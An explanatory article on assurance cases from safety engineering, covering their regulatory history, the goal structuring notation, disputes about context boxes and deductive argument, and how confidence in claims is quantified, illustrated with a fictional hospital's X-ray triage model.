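# Assurance cases from safety engineering and their use in auditing deployed machine-learning systems

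## What is an assurance case, and where did it come from?

An assurance case is a reasoned argument, with evidence behind it, that a system will behave as intended for a defined use in a defined setting. When the property in question is safety, engineers call it a safety case. The method grew up in British industry, first around nuclear reactors and later around chemical plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, and in several of these industries an operator may not run an installation without one. The definition follows SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the reference document for the diagram language in which many engineers write such arguments. (The SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional association.)

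Tim Kelly, a computer scientist at the University of York who did much to shape the method, explains the terms of such a definition one by one in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003). A safety case argues that a system is *acceptably* safe, because absolute safety is unattainable, and it does so for a particular *context*, because almost anything is dangerous if misused (Kelly's example is a house brick). Above all, it is an *argument*. Kelly had reviewed safety cases with hundreds of pages of fault trees, which are diagrams tracing a failure back to its possible causes, but almost no explanation of how the fault trees related to the safety objectives. A document titled "Safety Case" is not a safety case if it lacks that argument. Kelly's later teaching slides, *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011), distinguish the case itself, meaning the whole justification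 with all its supporting material, from the report that summarises it.

In safety engineering, a hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a tank of flammable liquid or a pump that can deliver too much insulin. Risk is the chance that the harm happens in a given situation, and engineers weigh that chance together with how bad the harm would be.

A British safety case has to show that the operator has brought risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) rather than eliminated it. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, explains that cost counts in deciding what is reasonably practicable, and that the greater the risk, the more an employer can reasonably be expected to spend on controls. Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Patterns*, set out what a claim of ALARP requires. They sort the known hazards into intolerable, tolerable and negligible risks, using definitions that usually come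 from a regulator or a standard. Engineers must either remove the hazard behind an intolerable risk or reduce the risk to a lower class. For a negligible risk, the operator only has to show that it is negligible. A tolerable risk needs three supporting claims: that the hazard comes with some benefit and so has to stay, that the operator has taken measures against it, and that the cost of reducing the risk further would be out of proportion to the gain. Kelly and McDermid warn that unless people agree beforehand on what counts as disproportionate, risks of the same size get very different amounts of effort.

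The operator of the installation writes the case. Wilkinson, who worked on offshore safety for the Australian government, gives two reasons: whoever creates a risk should have to manage it, and nobody else knows the plant well enough. Leaving the job to outsiders can go badly wrong, and *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts how it did before the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006. Independent assessors typically examine and challenge the argument, according to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of practice in six British industries. A regulator then decides whether to accept the case, and can forbid the activity if the case has serious gaps. Once the regulator accepts the case, Wilkinson explains, it is an offence for the operator to run the plant in any way other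 than the one in the case.

When a regulator accepts a case, the operator stays responsible for the remaining risk. The regulator has judged only that this risk is tolerable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for safety at work, published its criteria for such decisions in 2001. Workers and neighbours, who would be harmed in an accident, do not sign anything, although Wilkinson lists the workforce's part in preparing the case among the features common to all the British regimes.

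### From rules to goals

Early safety law named a hazard and prescribed the remedy. The historical chapter of *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes an example from 1862, when the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery and blocked the only mineshaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. Such rules can work very well. Wilkinson cites British regulations of 1965 that forbade anyone to use a power press after a change of tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested its safety devices. Many people credited the regulations with a dramatic fall in accidents, though he doubts that they would have done as much without active inspectors. According to Rushby, the weakness of prescriptive rules is that each responds to an accident that has already happened, so they help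 less as new machines become less like the old ones.

The alternative, also old, is to state the goal and leave the means open. The Factories Act of 1961, restating law from the early 1900s, required that every dangerous part of machinery "be securely fenced", without specifying which parts or how. The safety case added a duty on operators to explain in writing why their own arrangements meet the goal.

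The nuclear industry took this up first. In 1957 one of the reactors producing plutonium at Windscale, in the north-west of England, caught fire. In response, Parliament passed the first Nuclear Installations Act in 1959 and created an inspectorate. The inspectors at first had authority only over civil power stations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, so the law did not cover Windscale.

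Accounts of when the first safety case appeared do not quite agree. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Rushby does the same, and adds that legislation made safety cases compulsory in 1965. But the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* deals with site licences, and the duty to write a safety case comes from the conditions attached to a licence. HSE's *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions* describes a standard set of these, most of which leave the licensee to devise "adequate arrangements". The Office for Nuclear Regulation, the present regulator, identifies condition 23 as the one that requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. HSE was created in the 1970s, so its standard wording cannot be as old as the Act. The report that a builder submits before construction developed separately. Nuclear Engineering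 International traces it to the early 1970s, when inspectors stopped work on the reactors at Hartlepool over the design of their boilers. Redesign and modification took nearly 18 months, and the national electricity company wanted to avoid another such surprise so late in a project. The most defensible reading is that engineers were writing safety justifications for reactors by the late 1950s, that the 1965 Act provided the licensing framework, and that the present formal duties were added within that framework over time.

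Elsewhere the change began with a government inquiry into health and safety law, chaired by Lord Robens, which no particular disaster had prompted. The committee reported in 1972, arguing that those who create risks should control them, that regulations should set goals, and that the standard should be what is reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974. In the same year an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and HSE began work on rules that would have required hazardous sites to produce something very like a safety case. Before those rules came into force, a plant at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. The resulting European directive drew heavily on the British ideas. Britain put it into law in 1984, requiring manufacturers to write a safety report covering their dangerous substances, their management system, possible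 major accidents and the measures against them.

The offshore oil industry was not part of this until 1988, when the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea and 167 men died. (Kelly's 2011 slides place Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail crash in the 1990s, but both happened in 1988.) Lord Cullen's 1990 report on Piper Alpha endorsed the safety case, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations of 1992 made it a legal requirement. As Sujan and colleagues summarise him, Cullen thought the case was mainly to assure operators that they had been systematic and thorough, and only secondarily to satisfy the regulator. Wilkinson gives the example of a 1970s platform whose operator, while preparing its case, noticed that a later modification had left long runs of pressure-relief pipe with no emergency shutdown valves. The operator spent some £6 million fixing this.

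### Toulmin's model of argument

The new laws required a safety case but gave engineers little help in arguing one. Engineers had already faced this difficulty in the late 1970s, when Britain was considering switching from its own gas-cooled reactors to an American design that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown. Until then, a nuclear safety case had been a narrative about the design and the reasons for it. Rushby reports that the engineers working on the British case could find no good way to fit the computers into such a narrative. They developed the "structured safety case", which had to include an argument explaining how the evidence met the goals.

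For years these arguments were written in ordinary prose and were hard to review. Kelly, John McDermid and their York colleague S. P. Wilson wrote in 1995 that they invariably had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to work out their structure, though they often found a convincing argument once they had done so.

Some of the people working on assurance cases drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose book *The Uses of Argument* (1958) described the general structure of practical reasoning. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the six elements of that structure, illustrated below with the paper's running example of an insulin pump. The *claim* is the conclusion, for example that the pump will not overdose a patient in routine use. The *data* are the facts offered in support, such as bench tests in which the pump stopped at its dose limit every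 time. The *warrant* is the reason the data support the claim, here that a pump that stops on the bench will also stop at the bedside. The *backing* is the support for the warrant, which might be the record of earlier pumps. A *rebuttal* describes circumstances in which the claim would fail, such as someone loading insulin of the wrong strength. The *qualifier*, such as "very probably", indicates how strongly the speaker means the claim.

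This suits safety better than formal proof does, because a safety argument is almost always inductive, meaning that its premises make the conclusion likely but don't guarantee it. Nobody can test every path through even a moderately large program or know everything about the setting in which it will run.

Researchers still disagree about whether Toulmin was the right guide for assurance cases. Rushby thinks his influence was unfortunate. In classical logic, one can check that a conclusion follows from its premises without knowing what the premises are about. Toulmin was considering disputes over ethics and aesthetics, in which the parties may not even share premises, and he gave up this separation between reasoning and subject matter. Rushby wants to restore it by making each inner step of the argument as strict as a step in a proof and confining all doubt to the evidence at the bottom, though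 he grants that it is not yet known whether this is feasible. Hawkins thinks the existing notations, which build on Toulmin's work, already contain everything a good safety case needs, and that the problems come from how people use them. If Rushby is right, a reviewer with no knowledge of insulin pumps could check much of the safety argument for one. On Toulmin's account, the warrant is itself a statement about pumps, so judging it takes someone who knows them.

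### How York and Adelard drew the argument

A research project at York called ASAM ("A Safety Argument Manager") tried to apply Toulmin's scheme directly to industrial safety cases. It did not work well because Toulmin's diagram shows a single step, while the industrial users, according to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, needed to present their reasoning at several levels of abstraction. A writer can chain steps together by using the claim of one as data for the next. But a safety case for an aircraft engine may contain hundreds of claims, and when each has its own warrant, backing and rebuttal in the diagram, readers have no natural way to look at the top few levels and leave the rest for later.

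In the successor project, ASAM-II, the York researchers took the missing hierarchy from requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a system has to do before anyone builds it. Requirements engineers had begun to use trees of goals. In KAOS, the method the York group had in mind, they start from what the whole system must achieve and split each goal into smaller ones until each can be assigned to a single component or person. The York researchers combined this approach with Toulmin's model of argument to create the goal structuring notation (GSN), in which a claim (a "goal") is supported by subclaims and ultimately by evidence, with the reasoning and context written alongside. Partners including Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace and Lloyd's Register tried it out.

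GSN includes Toulmin's claim and data, and its strategy box plays the role of his warrant, but it originally had no equivalent of his rebuttal. The symbols that Kelly and McDermid list in the 1990s include none for a reason to doubt the claim, and the standard didn't add one until 2021.

The first papers on GSN, in 1994 and 1995, illustrated it without defining it exactly, and early users drew inconsistent diagrams. Kelly supplied the definition, together with a six-step procedure, in his doctoral thesis of 1998. The writer states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy for supporting it, states what the strategy takes for granted, works the strategy out as a set of smaller claims, and goes round again until a claim is simple enough for evidence to support it directly. (York's list of references has 1999 for the thesis. The GSN standard has 1988, which cannot be right, as Kelly arrived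 at York as a research student in 1994.)

Two extensions came soon after the first papers. In 1997 Kelly and McDermid published the idea of argument patterns. Engineers were already copying text from one project's safety case into the next, so a faulty argument could spread unnoticed, or a sound one could be reused where its assumptions no longer held. A pattern is a GSN diagram with blanks in it, such as "{System X} is safe", plus notes on when to use it and when not to. Kelly's ALARP argument, with its three classes of risk, dates from February of that year. Then in 2000, according to York, the aerospace industry asked for a way to build a safety case out of modules. Aircraft makers were moving towards shared onboard computers that run many functions at once, and wanted to certify the parts without redoing the whole argument each time. Each module contains its own argument and evidence,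 and specifies what it provides to the other modules and what it requires from them. Habli and colleagues found very little reported reuse of patterns, particularly between organisations, and call the wider adoption of modular cases an open question.

The core notation did spread, and nobody seems to dispute that GSN is the most widely used notation of its kind. York reports that Adelard, a London consultancy, had licensed its safety-case software to 3,000 users, most of whom drew GSN with it, and that Adelard estimated that 75% of British military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case. These figures are from about 2013, and York compiled them to demonstrate the impact of its own research. A group of companies and academics began writing a common standard for GSN in 2007 and issued it in November 2011. The second version, of January 2018, made clarifications and minor corrections. The third,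 of May 2021, reworked the notation for modules, introduced a way to draw a challenge to a claim, and added markers that link a step to a separate argument about how much confidence the step deserves.

Adelard's own notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), grew out of the consultancy's work on safety cases for computer-based systems. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) sets out the method around it. GSN and CAE diagrams differ mainly in the shapes of their boxes and the direction of their arrows, but Rushby sees a larger difference in emphasis. A GSN diagram shows the overall structure at a glance, whereas CAE gives more room to the written justification of each step, which may be long. The choice between them matters less than it might seem, and Adelard's own software supports both.

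By then people were using such arguments for security and general dependability as well as safety, and "assurance case" became the broader name. Civil aviation had kept to lists of objectives, and its guidelines for airborne software, DO-178C, still set 71 objectives for the most critical programs without explicitly giving the reasons for them. But since 2011 a developer who wants to use a different method may justify it with an assurance case.

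### The parts of a deployed machine-learning system

Every definition so far uses the word "system". Kelly lets it cover pipework, software or even the written procedures that staff follow, as long as the case makes clear which version it is about and where the system's boundaries are. In machine learning, a boundary drawn around only the trained model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, would leave out parts of what people use. A bank's customer-service assistant, for example, also includes the instructions that the bank places ahead of every conversation, and filters, often separate models, that block certain questions and answers. The model may have tools, meaning other software that it can operate, perhaps to look up a balance or cancel a card. It also draws on data sources, such as the current list of fees, while answering. The system includes the users too, because they decide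 what the assistant has to deal with and may try things that no tester thought of.

All of these affect whether the assistant does harm, and most can change while the weights stay the same. They also tend to have different owners. One company trains the model, the bank writes the instructions, and a third firm may supply the filter, so it is less obvious than on an oil platform which operator should write the case. The system may also change after the case is written. Safety cases have traditionally rested on the assumption that engineers can assess the risks before the system goes into use. The University of York's *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering* calls that assumption questionable to begin with, and plainly invalid for systems that adapt their behaviour in operation.

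## What does a GSN diagram assert?

A diagram in the goal structuring notation is a set of boxes joined by arrows, with the most general claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The core notation has six kinds of box and two kinds of arrow, which SCSC briefly defines in the 2021 version of its standard. Most of the definitions are intuitive, but some of the rules about the arrows are less obvious. Experts still disagree about what a context box does and whether subclaims prove the claim above them or only make it likely.

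As an example, a fictional hospital uses version 1.0 of a machine-learning model to rank its chest X-rays, and radiologists read the highest-ranked images first. A radiologist still reads every image, so the main danger is delay. If the model ranks the image of a collapsed lung near the bottom, the patient may wait hours before anyone notices. Patients could also wait if the model stopped working and the staff had no plan for that.

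| GSN element | Shape | What the author writes in it | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, in one sentence that can be true or false | Top claim: "Version 1.0 is acceptably safe for ordering chest X-rays at this hospital." Subclaims: "Version 1.0 ranks low fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent images" and "Outages of the model do not delay urgent images." |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A brief description of how the subclaims support the claim | "Argument over the ways the model could delay an urgent image" |
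| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | "Report of the test on 3,000 urgent images" (the model ranked none of them low) and "Record of the outage drill" |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that explains a claim or strategy or limits its scope | "Version 1.0; the hospital's present scanners and patients" |
| Assumption | Oval with an A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support | "The test images resemble those seen in use." |
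| Justification | Oval with a J | The reason for a claim or strategy, or for its wording | "The hospital's radiologists chose the limit of 1 in 1,000." |

GSN's wording rules keep claims separate from evidence. A goal has to be a full sentence, so "safety of version 1.0" is not a valid goal. A solution has to be a noun phrase, because it names evidence, such as a test report, rather than stating a claim. Whatever the author thinks the 3,000 images show has to go in the goal rectangle above the solution circle, where a reader can disagree with it. A hollow diamond under a claim marks it as undeveloped, meaning that the author has not yet argued for it.

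### What the arrows mean

The solid-headed arrow, SupportedBy, runs from a claim down to a strategy, a subclaim or an item of evidence, and from a strategy down to subclaims. The hollow-headed arrow, InContextOf, runs from a claim or a strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. (Rushby points out that the two arrowheads are redundant, since the reader can already tell which arrow it is from the shape of the box at its end.) No arrow can start at an item of evidence, which is drawn as a circle, so the hospital has to attach its assumption about the test images to the claim that the test report supports, rather than to the report itself.

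Arrows may not form a loop, so a claim can't support itself, even indirectly, or supply its own context. Suppose the hospital argued that the test images resemble those in use because the model does well on both, and that the model does well in use because the test images resemble those in use. A reader might miss the circle in prose if the two passages were twenty pages apart, but in a diagram the arrows would lead back to where they started. A box may have several parents, though, so one test report can support two different claims.

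An author who draws two subclaims under a claim asserts that the subclaims, if both true, are enough to establish the claim. SCSC treats the arrows from a claim to its subclaims as a single indivisible relationship, so neither subclaim has to be enough alone. A critic can attack the argument by showing that a subclaim is false, or by granting both subclaims and showing that they are not enough. The X-ray argument is open to the second attack. A model that marks every image as urgent never ranks an urgent image low, and its outages do no harm if the staff have a good plan for them. Both subclaims are then true, yet the urgent images wait in the same long queue as everything else. The author needs another subclaim, perhaps a limit on how many ordinary images the model ranks high.

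The strategy box explains the author's reasoning but doesn't change what the author asserts about the subclaims and the claim. *PLACIDUS* (2024), a method for building assurance cases for families of related software products, leaves strategies out of its formal version of GSN because they help readers but give the author nothing further to show. Rushby dislikes diagrams without strategies. If the author gives no strategy, each reader supplies one, and these may differ. In the X-ray example, one reviewer might assume that the author divided the problem by hazard, and look for a missing hazard. Another might assume that the author divided it by component, into the model and the server that runs it, and look for a missing component.

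The strategy is also a natural place to state a sideclaim, a condition that must hold for the step from the subclaims to the claim to be sound. SCSC gives the example of a strategy that argues over all hazards, with the assumption that "all credible hazards have been identified". When an assumption is attached to a goal instead, the author asserts the claim only for circumstances in which the assumption is true.

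Under SCSC's rules, a claim with two strategies beneath it needs both. Suppose the hospital adds a second line of argument for its top claim, using a year of records from another hospital with the same model. A reader might take this for a fallback in case the first line fails, but the core notation cannot show that either line would be enough. An author can draw a choice, such as "1 of 3", in a reusable pattern, but must settle it before delivering the finished argument. If the other hospital's records turn out to be useless, the diagram does not show whether the remaining line is strong enough alone. Rushby reads a pair of strategies as shorthand for two intermediate claims that the author left out, and would prefer to see them written.

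A context or assumption applies to the claim it is attached to and to everything below that claim. The context box on the top claim limits every subclaim and item of evidence to version 1.0 and to this hospital's scanners and patients, and nothing below may contradict it. Test results from version 0.9 would contradict it unless the author argued that they also hold for version 1.0. The assumption about the test images is attached lower down, to the claim about ranking, so it covers that claim and the test report but not outages. A justification applies only where it is attached, so an author who wants to give the same reason for a limit elsewhere has to link it again. This makes sense because a justification doesn't change a claim's meaning, while context and assumptions can. To understand a claim near the bottom of a large diagram, a reader therefore has to check everything above it, which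 may be on another page.

Even a GSN diagram that follows every rule records only what its author asserts. The hospital could draw the same boxes and arrows for a test it had never run. SCSC states that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument, and it leaves the reader to judge whether the support is adequate. Its more modest claim is that GSN should help engineers and assessors understand an argument, so that they debate it better and agree sooner.

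### Is a context box a claim?

A reviewer may reasonably wonder what to do with the box "Version 1.0; the hospital's present scanners and patients". In *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, Graydon (2014) examined the two most authoritative descriptions of GSN at the time, Kelly's thesis and the first version of the standard, and found that neither settles this. In his example, a context box with the words "Control System Definition" is attached to the claim that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. He finds three ways to read the box.

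The box might be a claim that the system in operation matches the definition. A reviewer would then have to check the claim, because a false premise undermines the conclusion. Or the box might identify which system the author is talking about, in which case it can't be true or false. Or it might just point to a document with more details. Its effect on the argument is then unclear, since different readers may look up different things.

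These readings come apart as soon as the hospital in the example buys a new scanner. If the context box is a claim about which scanners the hospital uses, the claim is now false and part of the argument has failed. If the box identifies the scanners that the author had in mind, nothing in the argument is false, but the argument no longer covers all the images that the model handles. And if the box points to the hospital's equipment register, the register now lists the new scanner, and it is hard to tell whether the argument applies to it. (A new version of the model raises the same difficulty.)

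Graydon thought the standard's guidance ruled out reading context as a claim, because under it authors should not use a context box for information meant to support a claim's validity. But in 2011 Hawkins, Kelly, John Knight and Graydon himself had proposed a style of safety argument in which a separate confidence argument gives reasons to trust each context box. That makes sense only if a context box can be wrong. In their argument for an insulin pump, the list of credible hazards is a context box, and no subclaim states that the list is complete. The argument depends on the list being complete, so the context box serves as a premise. Kelly, who had written the original definition, was also an author of the proposal that conflicts with it.

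Graydon imagines two reviewers who divide a large argument between them. Reviewer A sees a hazard list in a context box, takes it as an explanation of the term "hazard list", and finds nothing to check. Reviewer B, working further down, takes the same box as a claim that the list is complete and correct, and assumes that whoever reviewed the upper part has checked it. Neither reviewer checks the list, so the system may go into service with a serious hazard that nobody has dealt with. Graydon gives no case in which this has happened, but it wouldn't take much carelessness, because each reviewer follows a reading that the published definitions allow.

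His remedy is to use context boxes only to define terms. Each has the form "X : Y", where X is a phrase in the argument and Y is its meaning, and readers should treat the argument as if Y replaced X everywhere. An author may not give a term two meanings in the same part of the argument or define a term using itself. Anything that could be false has to go elsewhere in the argument. When Graydon rewrites the insulin pump argument this way, "Hazard log contains all credible hazards" becomes a subclaim that needs evidence. In the X-ray example, the context box would give the exact model file and settings that "version 1.0" refers to. A separate subclaim would state that the hospital is running this file, and someone would have to check the server to support it.

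Graydon accepts that the proposal makes diagrams wordier, since authors can no longer attach a document once and use it for several purposes. He also admits that engineers may use context boxes in ways he didn't find, because so few safety arguments are public. Rushby likes the proposal and goes further. If context boxes only define terms, he sees no need to draw them, since a link from the term to its definition would do. For the other two readings, he thinks an assumption or a further premise is the better element.

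SCSC did not adopt Graydon's rule in 2021. The current standard describes context as defining or limiting the scope of a claim, which fits identification. But it also describes a contextual statement as making an assertion, and it still lets authors attach a confidence argument to a context link. An auditor reading a GSN diagram can't tell from the notation which boxes somebody has checked and which are only definitions. Graydon's separation would help most in a case like the hospital's, where the equipment and the patients can change without anyone updating the diagram.

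### Does the claim follow, or only become likely?

In SCSC's wording, true subclaims are "sufficient to establish" that the claim above them is true, and it uses much the same words for the link between a test report and the claim that the report supports. Taken literally, this is deduction, where true premises guarantee the conclusion. For the test report it can't be literal. Suppose the model really ranks low exactly 1 in 1,000 urgent images, so that the claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 is false. The chance that it makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen urgent images is 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 5%. A model that fails the hospital's limit could, with some luck, pass the hospital's test perfectly. (The formal version of GSN in *PLACIDUS* does take the link literally and accepts as evidence only a proof of the claim. That can work for some mathematical analyses of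 software, but it would rule out the hospital's test.)

The harder question is about the steps higher up, from subclaims to claims. Rushby, who wants to leave all doubt to the evidence, argues that every one of them should be deductive. Suppose an author admits that the subclaims *p*₁ and *p*₂ only suggest the claim *c*. Something must be missing, some further statement *a* that would close the gap:

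*p*₁ and *p*₂ suggest *c*

*a* and *p*₁ and *p*₂ imply *c*

If nobody can imagine any such *a*, the original step was worthless. If the author knows what *a* is, leaving it out would be irresponsible. If the author doesn't know, nobody can estimate how large the gap is, so nobody can judge how much the step is worth. In the X-ray argument, *a* has to cover the model that marks everything as urgent and any other way the model could delay an urgent image. Adding *a* makes the argument longer but gives reviewers a definite statement to test.

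Rushby adds that deductive steps let people review a large case one step at a time. Once an author labels a step inductive, a reviewer can no longer judge it by itself and has to check whether another part of the case fills the gap it leaves.

Philosophers of science have long objected that perhaps no statement about the physical world supports a strictly deductive step, because no one can list all the exceptions. A metal bar, for example, expands in proportion to its rise in temperature unless something rigid encloses part of it or somebody is hammering one end flat. Rushby replies that this may be good philosophy but gives engineers nothing to act on. Reviewers have very little to challenge when an author writes "the claim holds under these conditions, but there may be others", but they will look for an exception if the author says that these are the only conditions that matter. Rushby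 grants that, as philosophy, claiming to know all the conditions that matter is hubris. When engineers complain that their evidence can't support subclaims strong enough for deduction, he answers that they should change the design of the system.

Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, doubts that this gains much. He considers an argument that most safety cases contain in some form: the engineers looked for hazards adequately and dealt acceptably with every hazard they found, so they have dealt acceptably with all the hazards. An accident from a hazard they missed would refute the conclusion but leave both premises true. An author can make the step deductive by changing the first premise to "the engineers have identified all the hazards", but this moves the uncertainty into that premise, which nobody can prove.

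Rushby would agree that it has moved, since he proposes moving it. He and Graydon disagree about whether the move helps people find mistakes, which could be measured, but there is little evidence. Both cite a review by William Greenwell and colleagues, who looked for bad reasoning in three real safety arguments. Graydon counts 45 instances, of which 16 involved reasons that did not fit the claim and 10 involved misleading or ambiguous language. None was strictly an error of logical form, which a computer could detect without interpreting the words. Rushby concedes that these faults don't correspond exactly to errors in logic, but he thinks a deductive style would make them rarer and easier to spot. That is plausible, because an author who has to state every condition may notice a bad one, but neither he nor Graydon has experimental evidence for it.

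Much of Graydon's criticism concerns a more ambitious idea, translating safety arguments into symbols and having software check them. He illustrates the risk with a fictional "Desert Bank". Given the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, a logic program concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. Every step is valid, but a person sees at once that "bank" has two meanings. Graydon also surveyed twenty papers that proposed making assurance arguments formal in some way. Six of them claimed or implied that checking by machine would justify more confidence, and none offered substantial evidence. He credits Rushby as the only one in the group to acknowledge openly that the benefit is a hypothesis that needs testing. Symbolic arguments would also be unreadable to managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors who do not know symbolic logic.

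Graydon notes that deduction doesn't require symbols. An author can write a deductive argument in ordinary English and have people check it, so someone who accepts all of his doubts about software can still ask for deductive steps. Bandur and McDermid (2015), in *Informing Assurance Case Review Through a Formal Interpretation of GSN Core Logic*, spare readers the symbols in another way. They formalised part of GSN to work out what must be true for an argument to be free of internal contradictions, then turned the results into plain-language questions that a reviewer can ask about an argument. An argument can pass such a review and still be wrong about the world. To formalise GSN, they also had to decide what a context is. Their contexts contain axioms (statements that the argument takes as true) as well as definitions, whereas Graydon would allow only definitions.

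More recent papers still differ. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto by Rushby and Robin Bloomfield of Adelard, calls for arguments that are mostly deductive but written in natural language, and permits inductive steps "if absolutely necessary". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies this approach to the most advanced AI models, is less strict. It expects a safety case to mix deductive and inductive steps, and counts the case as logically sound if every deductive step is valid and every inductive step passes a threshold of probability or credibility chosen in advance. In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025), a strategy is sound only if the claim is true whenever all its subclaims are. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) attaches to each link one judgment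 of how credible the conclusion is if the premise is true, and another of how credible it is if the premise is false.

The hospital's diagram would look the same under any of these readings. Rushby thinks authors whose steps are not all deductive should bring back Toulmin's qualifier and label each step as deductive or not. The core notation has no symbol for these labels, so an author who means "probably" has to write it out.

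## How is doubt about a claim recorded?

Many claims in a safety case include a probability, such as the hospital's claim that its model gives a low rank to fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent images. The claim is still either true or false, because the model's true rate is either below 1 in 1,000 or it isn't. Weaver, Despotou and colleagues make this point in *Combining Software Evidence* about claims that state a failure rate per hour. An assessor's confidence in the claim is a separate matter. The model made no mistakes on 3,000 urgent images, so an assessor who began by thinking every error rate equally likely would now be about 95% sure that the claim is true. A longer test could raise that confidence without changing the claim.

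Anyone deciding whether to use a system needs both numbers. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) shows how they interact, using the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety functions of computer-based systems. For functions that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, the level depends on the average probability that they fail when needed. SIL *n* means a probability between 10⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ and 10⁻ⁿ. A SIL 1 function fails on between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 demands, and a SIL 2 function on between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The 1998 edition of the standard, which the paper examines, doesn't specify how confident anyone must be that a function belongs in its level.

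Suppose an assessor thinks the most likely probability of failure is 0.003, in the middle of SIL 2. The true value can't be below zero but could be many times higher than 0.003, so the assessor's beliefs have a long tail of higher values, which pulls the average above the most likely value. In the log-normal model that Bloomfield and colleagues use, the average is e^(1.5σ²) times the most likely value, where σ measures how widely the assessor's beliefs are spread. The average matters to anyone relying on the function because it is the assessor's probability that the function will fail the next time it is needed. If the assessor is less than about 67% confident that the function is SIL 2 or better, the average is above 0.01, which is in SIL 1. Under one part of the standard, a developer who relies on operating history needs 70% confidence, barely above that threshold.

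Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 experts to judge a safety function from a nuclear research project. Three doubted it so much that they gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it was SIL 2 or better, but their beliefs implied an average failure rate of 0.01, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 1.

Few experts could describe their beliefs as a whole curve. An expert may only be willing to say "I am 1 − *x* sure that the probability of failure is below *y*." The most pessimistic reading puts the probability at *y* if the expert is right and at 1, certain failure, if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

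(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

For the hospital, *x* is 0.05 and *y* is 0.001, so the bound is about 0.051, or 1 urgent image in 20. Nearly all of that comes from the doubt. If the requirement is 1 in 1,000 and the expert claims 1 in 10,000, the expert has to be 99.91% sure. For a requirement of 1 in 100,000, the expert would have to be more than 99.999% sure, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that a real expert would say so or be believed. The bound is high because it assumes that the system fails every time if the expert is wrong. An expert who could rule out being wrong by more than a factor of 100 would get a smaller bound, but that claim is harder to defend.

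Assessors already make rougher allowances of this kind. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, they discounted the claimed reliability of the reactor's shutdown software by a factor of ten because of doubts about how its developers had worked. Bloomfield and colleagues would add a companion to the ALARP principle, under which operators should be "as confident as reasonably practicable" (ACARP) that a claim is true. But *x* and *y* still come from somebody's judgement. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe this as inevitable because much of the uncertainty is a lack of knowledge rather than chance.

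### A separate argument about confidence

A reviewer who reads "95% sure" doesn't learn what the remaining doubt is about. Suppose a radiologist notices that all 3,000 test images came from one of the hospital's two scanners. The model may do worse on images from the other scanner, and somebody should write that down where reviewers will see it.

Safety engineers have usually put doubts about a claim, and their answers to them, into the safety argument itself. In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues objected in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* that this leads engineers to include anything with some bearing on safety, so the argument rambles and its weak points are easy to miss. They proposed splitting it in two. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls its hazards. The confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting the safety argument,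 for example that the testers followed their procedure and tested the right version. They called the two together an *assured safety argument*.

An assurance claim point is a small black square on an arrow in the safety argument. It refers the reader to the part of the confidence argument that justifies what the author asserts by drawing that arrow.

In the paper's insulin-pump example, a context box in the safety argument refers to the pump's design document. The confidence argument has to show that this document is trustworthy and is the right one to use. It does this mainly by listing the assurance deficits, which are gaps in knowledge that prevent complete confidence, and explaining why the remaining ones are acceptable. One deficit is that the word processor may have corrupted the document. Hawkins and colleagues answer that it probably didn't, because nobody has reported such faults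 in the word processor, and that the safety argument would hold up even if it did, because tests of the finished pump would reveal the error.

Another deficit is that a patient may have altered the pump, so it no longer matches its document. The response is that there are no reports of tampering and that the pump's own checks would very probably detect it. The lack of reports is weak support unless someone would have noticed and reported tampering, so the response depends mostly on the checks.

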